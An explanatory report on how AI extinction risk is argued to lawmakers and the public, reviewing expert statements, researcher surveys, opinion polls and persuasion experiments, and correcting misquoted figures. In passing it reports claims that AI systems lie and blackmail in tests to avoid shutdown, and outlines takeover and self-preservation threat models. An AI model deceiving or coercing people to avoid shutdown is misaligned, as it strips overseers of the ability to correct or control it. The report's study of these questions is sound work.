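# Presenting AI Extinction Risk to Officials and the Public: Expert Opinion, Papers, Demonstrations and What Persuades

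## The claim, the audiences and how a change of mind is measured

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. Some AI researchers and campaign groups think the chance is large enough that governments should act, and they try to persuade lawmakers and the public of this. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, and by that November the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Campaigners support the claim with expert statements, published papers, demonstrations of AI systems, photographs and film. Researchers have since begun to test which of these change people's minds.

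### The argument in five steps

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has published a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, with objections to each. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person or organization), gives the public a shorter version in *What is AI Extinction Risk?* The chain of argument below roughly combines the two, and most of the objections are from AI Impacts.

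1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and mean to make them far more capable than people. (Objection: people already own software that vastly outperforms them, and it has not disempowered anyone.)
2. Nobody can set such a system's goals precisely, because developers train it instead of writing it line by line, so its goals will conflict with human welfare. (Objection: it is unclear that AI tends to acquire bad goals, and a model that learns from human writing may pick up human values with it.)
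3. A system that competent will gain the power to achieve its goals. (Objection: power takes many forms, and cleverness may not beat the others. Elephants are much smarter than beetles and do not rule them.)
4. People will not be able to take control back. (Objection: people keep corporations in check, though a corporation can do more than any individual.)
5. A world that such systems control ends in human extinction. (Objection: powerful countries dominate weaker ones without exterminating them, and most colonies eventually became independent.)

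The main argument on AI Impacts' list stops before step 5. It concludes that AI systems would steer the future against human interests, which would be bad but would not necessarily kill anyone. ControlAI goes further and warns that AI could "wipe out humanity". A speaker who has argued only that humans would lose control of AI still needs to show how that leads to extinction, and an alert listener will notice if that step is missing.

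The chain also explains why informed people disagree so widely. The chance that all five steps hold is the product of the chances of each, given the ones before it. Someone who puts 90% on every step ends at 59%. Someone who puts 70% on every step ends at 17%, and at 50% a step the answer is about 3%. (This covers one route only. Another on AI Impacts' list has AI speeding up the invention of other dangerous technologies. But AI Impacts warns that its arguments often describe the same scenario in different concepts, so nobody should count ten arguments as ten independent reasons.)

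### What can count as evidence

Extinction by AI has never happened and would leave no survivors, so communicators cannot cite a death toll as a campaign against smoking can. Critics stress this, and the *Washington Post*, in a passage quoted in the article *Big bang, low bar*, called it "a purely hypothetical risk". Communicators therefore rely on testimony, research findings and demonstrations.

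Testimony can show how many informed people believe the claim, but it supports the claim only to the extent that those people are good judges of it. AI Impacts reports that the median member of the relevant expert groups often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at about 0.4% to 5%. It also says it knows of no such group with demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

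A research finding can show that a particular system did a particular thing under stated conditions, which bears on one step of the argument, usually the second. ControlAI says that AI systems already lie and blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. If those tests are sound, they are evidence against the hope that trained systems will have the goals their makers intended. They do not show that a system could win a contest with humanity, and ControlAI concedes on the same page that today's systems "aren't powerful or autonomous enough" to cause catastrophic harm.

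A single clear demonstration can show that a capability exists now, which is enough to answer someone who thinks machines cannot do such a thing. It leaves open how often the system does it and what later systems will do.

### The audiences

According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), surveys about AI usually sample one of three audiences: the general public, AI experts, or elites such as chief executives, academics and policymakers. Lawmakers and their staff rank among the elites, but most have no training in AI research, so in that respect they resemble the public. Results from a public sample are therefore some guide to how officials will react, but an uncertain one, because officials also have to think about voters, colleagues and what a law could do.

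Experts are, on the whole, less worried about AI than the public is. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked each participant to rate a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The 119 academic experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the 1,110 members of the public, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. The study covers AI in general, so it does not show how experts rate extinction in particular, but it does mean that campaigners who cite worried experts are being selective about which experts they cite.

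### What a study can measure

A person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. Studies of persuasion therefore measure several outcomes, and readers need to know which one a reported success refers to.

- Belief is how probable a person thinks the event is. The usual measure is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
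- Concern is how much it worries them. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an example: it asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival.
- Salience is how high the issue ranks among everything else a person cares about. The magazine The Argument measured it by asking voters for their top two issues, in the poll behind *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).
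- Support for a policy is agreement with a specific measure, such as compulsory safety standards.
- Action is something the person does, such as signing a petition or calling a representative.

Even p(doom) has no standard definition. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked respondents for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Other researchers leave out that assumption or set a deadline, so people who answer different versions may be estimating the probability of different events.

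A message can change one belief without consistently changing another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract from the harms AI does today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three studies, which had 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, showed no consistent change. They rose on one measure in the first study, but the later studies did not firmly reproduce that. Participants also thought immediate harms were much more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

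So the headlines had the effect on belief that an extinction campaigner would want. But when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) ranked the themes it tested by willingness to act, existential risk came last.

### How researchers tell whether a message worked

Hoes and Gilardi ran survey experiments that randomly assigned participants to different messages. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference in their later answers comes from the message or from chance. One group read five headlines about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

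Statistical methods can partly guard against lucky results. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the customary 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that do not exist would still produce three or four apparent discoveries, so they also report figures corrected for the number of tests. In the third study, they asked the question about catastrophe on both a five-point and a ten-point scale. Only the five-point result remained statistically significant after correction. The probability of the ten-point result arising by chance if the headlines had no effect rose from 4% to 25%, too high for the result to be reliable.

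A pre/post survey is simpler. It asks people the same question before and after showing them something. Kestin and Soares ran one at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys, and their median p(doom) rose from 50% to 70%.

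That headline figure overstates the event's effect, because respondents picked from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Newcomers were the most likely to change theirs. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine went up and none went down, while of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority could hardly rise, since 93% agreed before the talk began.

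The larger problem is that there was no comparison group. The shift was too big to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The arguments may have caused it, or an hour of thinking about the question, or the mood of a room full of people who had chosen to attend a talk with that title. The researchers could have ruled out some of these explanations by asking a second audience the same questions before and after a lecture on another subject.

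Respondents also tend to give the answer they think the questioner wants, which researchers call a demand effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel pressure to report one, and that anonymous polling reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Survey experiments have the same problem, and randomization does not fix it, because people who have just read five headlines about catastrophe can guess what the study is about, while the control group gets no such hint. Measuring what people do partly helps, since most people will tick a box to be agreeable but fewer will call their representative.

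### American opinion in late 2026

Most Americans are already uneasy about AI, so a campaigner rarely has to create that unease. Besides the Quinnipiac poll and The Argument's, two surveys cover the pace of development. Labow (2026) reported one in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, for the AP-NORC Center, which polls with the Associated Press. The other is Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

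| Outcome | Poll (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30 | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| View of pace | Labow, September 24–28 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| View of pace | Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too fast, 19% right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
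| Belief | The Argument, May 29–June 3 | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Salience | The Argument, May 29–June 3 | What are your top two issues? | 6% named AI |
| Policy | Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 30 | Require independent safety standards, even if that slows AI? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. This does not mean that 73% expect extinction, since a person who puts the chance at 2% can still be somewhat concerned. The Argument's 27% comes closer to measuring expectation, though that poll covered registered voters and was taken a few months earlier.

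The concerned majority may not have the five-step argument in mind either. Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which did not force a choice, found in September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

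In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The wording still affected the percentages. When Pew offered a middle option, 37% chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In a March Quinnipiac poll without that option, 55% said AI would do more harm than good and 34% said the reverse.

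Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. Opt-in recruitment is a bigger problem for polls than for experiments. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies, so their averages may not match the country's. But the comparison between their randomly assigned groups still holds for the people who took part.

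Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI might end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. The gap is similar on the pace of AI development, but majorities of both parties think it is too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to Labow).

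The campaigners are weakest on salience. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. They made up nearly all the voters who thought it likely. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, expects opinion to move quickly once people see the danger in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans.

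## What experts have said and how to cite it accurately

Few lawmakers or voters can check the argument for extinction risk themselves, so campaigners often start by pointing to experts who believe it. They can quote signed expert statements, an international scientific report, or surveys of AI researchers. A signed statement shows that particular people hold a view, but only a survey can show how common that view is.

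### Two signed statements

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by experts and public figures: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center explained that people found the most severe risks hard to raise, and that it wanted to make known how many experts already took them seriously.

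Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed the statement. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The center sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

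The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it in good conscience. It also doesn't compare the sizes of the risks, though campaigners often do. In *Extinction from AI*, ControlAI tells the public that top experts have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety headlined its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" the day the statement was released. But two dangers can both deserve priority even if one is far more likely than the other. It is no less persuasive to tell an audience, accurately, that the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

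The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the second statement in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By the end of launch day, the institute was advertising more than 15,000 signatures.

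Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, but the main new feature was the political range of its signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. Few of them have any expertise in AI, and the statement does not mention extinction, so it is poor evidence of how likely extinction is. A speaker can still use it to show that people who agree on little else want this policy.

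The launch also showed how a carefully worded statement can be summarized carelessly. In the press release, Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that 95% of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence and that experts would like it banned. The institute's poll found that 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development, so the 95% apparently counts everyone else, whatever they answered. The poll result closest to the statement is the 64% who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. As for the ban, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said in the same release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

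Some researchers have since gone further in their own names, including Paul Christiano of Anthropic. Chivers (2026) covered his September 2026 warning in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

### The International AI Safety Report

Officials may give more weight to a document that governments asked for. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on what science knows about general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report came out on February 3, in time for a summit in India that month, according to PR Newswire's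 *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* addresses extinction in its discussion of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report says expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention, given how bad it could be. A campaigner can therefore tell a minister that an international scientific assessment treats loss of control as a serious open question, but can't honestly cite the report for a probability or for a consensus that it will happen.

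### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Most people get their numbers on expert opinion from AI Impacts, the project whose ten arguments for AI risk appeared earlier. In October 2023 its researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Everyone received a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume it will exist and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person later received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

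| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
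| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The third question's median is twice the second's, which looks odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the answers to the two questions differ less than the medians suggest. People like round numbers, so the middle answer tends to be either 5% or 10%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or above was 47% on the second question and 51% on the third, and that small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%.

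None of the four rows is about literal extinction alone. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* on the survey that nobody knows how much of the probability belongs to extinction and how much to other terrible outcomes. It cites some evidence that the extinction share is low, since some respondents wrote in different risks. ControlAI says that experts "really do mean that everyone, everywhere on Earth, could die". This is fair to some of the people it quotes, but this survey cannot support the claim.

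Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Citing only one of these findings, as a campaigner or an industry lobbyist might, could give a misleading picture of the survey even if the figure is accurate.

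*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites expert opinion both well and badly in one paragraph. It reports that in 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. That sentence includes the year, share, threshold and condition, so a reader could find the result. But the paragraph opens by claiming a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) is a significant threat, when 38% is a large minority rather than a consensus.

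### More recent surveys

The 2023 figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described those results as "coming soon". Other researchers have published newer surveys, but none replaces the 2023 survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, its 272 participants rated 24 risks from AI, including the chance that each would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put that chance above 10% for 18 of the risks if business continues as usual, and for five if people take practical steps to reduce the risks. Two of those five were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The definition of catastrophe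 makes these figures less alarming than they sound beside the AI Impacts survey. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, and a single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses.

In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress, but the question then was which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion. People can also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

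Even the organizers of a survey can misstate its results. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement of its expert panel, said the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario may think its probability is much higher or lower. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

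### Where PauseAI's 14% comes from

PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, it says that AI researchers "on average" see a 14% chance that superintelligent AI will lead to "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". It then asks whether readers would board a test flight if aircraft engineers gave a 14% chance of a crash.

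Another page on the same site, PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, traces the number to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and adds that the median was 5%. The survey drew 738 responses and asked the same question as the later survey in the table's first row, about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The mean for "extremely bad" was indeed 14%.

PauseAI's sentence misquotes "extremely bad" as "very bad", although respondents could assign probability to a milder bad outcome separately. It also replaces high-level machine intelligence with an AI "vastly more intelligent than humans". Respondents distinguished between the two, giving a median chance of only 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence. PauseAI's figure is also out of date, since the same question produced a mean of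 9% in 2023.

The median is the most important omission, because one extreme answer can change the mean much more than the median. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 75%. The mean is 14% and the median is 5%. Without the 75% answer, the mean falls to about 6.4% and the median stays at 5%.

The real answers were distributed in much the same way. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance at zero, and 48% put it at 10% or more. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), AI Impacts reports that 9% of respondents put it at 50% or more. That 9% alone must have contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the mean (9% times 50%).

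The mean is still legitimate, and a listener who thought every respondent equally likely to be right should act on 14%. But "researchers on average believe" sounds like it describes the typical researcher, who said 5%. PauseAI could have written that the median researcher gave 5% and nearly half gave at least 10%. That is accurate for 2022 and would survive a hostile fact-check. The question about the plane would work just as well after it.

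A second 14% figure is easy to confuse with the first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years and cites Wikipedia and PauseAI among its sources. This is the 2023 result in the table's last row, but the paper omits the 5% median and the words about disempowerment. Two surveys a year apart happened to produce nearly the same number from different questions, so anyone who sees "14%" needs to check the year and the wording of the question.

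### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster think of AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other cluster think of advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The two groups disagree at the start of the five-step argument, about what kind of thing companies are building, so debating the later steps is unlikely to bring them to agreement.

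In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is the most useful result for a campaigner, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The figures total 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and quoting either figure alone misrepresents their views.

Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23),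 with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field tested whether arguments would change these views by giving each participant one of four passages at random and asking for their opinions before and after reading it.

- Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine* summarizes the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals.
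- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is an older warning that deals mostly with other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* tells a vivid story about the near future.
- A *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI served as the control, since it does not mention extinction or human-level AI.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no reliable difference between passages. Participants rated Russell's passage the most convincing. One reader complained about a passage, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

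The experiment was too small to show whether experts hold robust worldviews, as Field infers from the small changes. 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. With groups that size, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and five minutes of reading would be very unlikely to move an expert that far. In far larger studies, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved members of the public by only about a quarter of a point.

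### Whether the forecasts deserve any weight

Skeptics point out that people who sign statements select themselves. How much this matters depends on the claim. The list of 2023 signatories cannot show what share of experts agree, because nobody recorded how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. But it is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist believes in extinction risk, since that takes only a few counterexamples.

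Survey respondents select themselves too, and 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried people were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that it offered payment to attract people with no particular interest, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%.

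That last result counters the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered the matter give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be a number researchers choose because it seems small but respectable. Only 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the subject. Respondents know how AI works, but forecasting its effects on civilization is a different skill, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that experts in many fields have forecast badly.

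The same respondents also contradicted one another on a simpler matter. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the change of wording moved the estimate by 69 years.

Wording can matter even more for rare events. Karger and colleagues (2023), whose work Grace and colleagues discuss, asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'. AI Impacts doubts that respondents to its own survey had such tiny numbers in mind. It argues that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted to give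 a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that the researchers who had thought hardest about the subject gave somewhat higher figures than the rest. It also notes that only one study has found the effect.

Karger and colleagues also asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, for the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved soon enough to score, and nobody has yet shown such skill over many decades, so their record gives critics of the campaigners little reason to prefer the lower figure. Forecasts of AI progress a year ahead can now be checked, as in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, but accuracy on those would be little evidence of accuracy about extinction.

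AI Impacts still defends asking researchers for these estimates. Governments that regulate AI, or decline to, already rely on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of the officials making the decision. The survey also disproves the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Both points are sound, and they justify telling a lawmaker that a large share of AI researchers will not rule out a disaster on the scale of extinction. But the 5% figure is not a measurement of the risk, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the survey's figures as rough estimates that need more careful study.

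## Whether citing experts changes minds

Campaigners cite experts in the hope that listeners will defer to them, but hardly anyone has tested whether this works for extinction risk. The most direct test is an informal poll by AI Impacts, in which expert opinion did worse than every other argument. Researchers have studied the tactic far more thoroughly for climate change, where telling people what scientists think changes their beliefs about scientific opinion much more than it changes their own views.

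### The AI Impacts poll

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". After reading one of eleven short arguments, each participant rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance again. Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' own list. The eleventh was a control, introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

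In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). Across the poll, the average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. Among 500 people, those percentages amount to 100 rises and 75 falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a gap that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the poll is only weak evidence that reading an argument raises people's estimates.

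AI Impacts also compared the arguments by how they moved p(doom).

| Effect on p(doom) | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised it most | People who gain great power from AI will choose outcomes that others find catastrophic; AI will help create dangerous technologies; change will come too fast to control |
| Raised it less | AI will be like a second, superior species; capable AI agents will have bad goals; people will hand decisions to AI because it makes them better |
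| Did poorly | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside; very large impacts bring large risks; competition can produce results nobody wants; AI might contribute to music (the control) |
| Did worst | Experts think the risk is substantial |

Expert opinion came last of the eleven arguments, below one about music. The researchers found this interesting because it is the argument that "people are constantly pointing at in public". But the result could be due to chance. Each argument had about 45 readers, of whom only about 16 would have changed their estimate. Even if all eleven arguments were equally persuasive, the worst would typically have about four more readers lowering their estimate than raising it.

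The ratings are even harder to interpret. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the one about music had the third-best score. The question did not specify what an argument should be compelling evidence for, so participants may have just found it a good argument about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

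The first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, gave a clearer result. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in later rounds estimates rose overall. The researchers compared rounds rather than randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments, so something else may also have changed. Still, lawmakers will hear the objections from somebody, so an argument that persuades only when objections are left out is not much use in a hearing. One reader of the poll suggested answering each counterargument directly below it. The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard both objections and answers, and its estimates rose, but there was no comparison group.

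### How a figure of 5% can lower people's estimates

Another reader suggested why citing expert opinion failed to persuade people. According to the argument participants read, experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but most participants had already given a higher estimate.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they are given. For illustration, the table assumes that people move a fifth of the way from their first estimate towards the figure they read, though this fraction is invented. Someone who starts at 24% and reads 5% would drop by 3.8 points, a fifth of the 19-point gap. The table applies the same fraction to the median of 5% and to PauseAI's mean of 14%.

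| First estimate | After reading 5% | After reading 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| 24% | 20.2% | 22.0% |

The same sentence raises a skeptic's estimate and lowers a worried person's. In a group that averages 24%, a pull of this strength towards 5% would lower the average by 3.8 points, more than cancelling the 1.3-point rise that the arguments produced overall. Members of the public do tend to start above 5%. In a separate survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, and only about 30% answered between 0 and 4%.

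The poll can't confirm the anchoring account, because a person who trusts AI researchers and learns that they say 5% has a good reason to move towards 5%. To distinguish this kind of learning from anchoring, a researcher could give some participants the argument without a number and others a number from an irrelevant source. High first answers may also fall when people are asked again, whatever they read in between. The reader who proposed anchoring suspected that the first answers were inflated anyway, reasoning that the world would look different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

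Before reading any argument, participants gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or used a slider. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

If people anchor on the numbers they hear, accurately quoting the median of 5% will tend to reassure an audience that is already worried. The same figure should be more persuasive to a lawmaker who thinks the chance is nearly zero. Quoting a higher number from one unusually pessimistic expert would raise estimates but misrepresent the field. The 2023 statement avoids this problem because it gives no probability. A lower estimate also may not matter much, since someone who falls from 24% to 20% still has good reason to want the government to act.

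### What the climate research found

In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how learning about scientific agreement could lead people to support action. In the model, someone learns that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then become surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more. These changes make them more willing to support public action. In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, the message raised perceived agreement, belief and worry rose with it, and people whose beliefs changed also tended to become more supportive of action.

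Critics have focused on the later steps. Researchers can't assign beliefs at random, as they can messages, so whatever changed people's beliefs may have changed their politics separately. Dan Kahan challenged the model's statistics and conclusions in 2017, van der Linden and colleagues replied, and some other researchers have failed to replicate the results.

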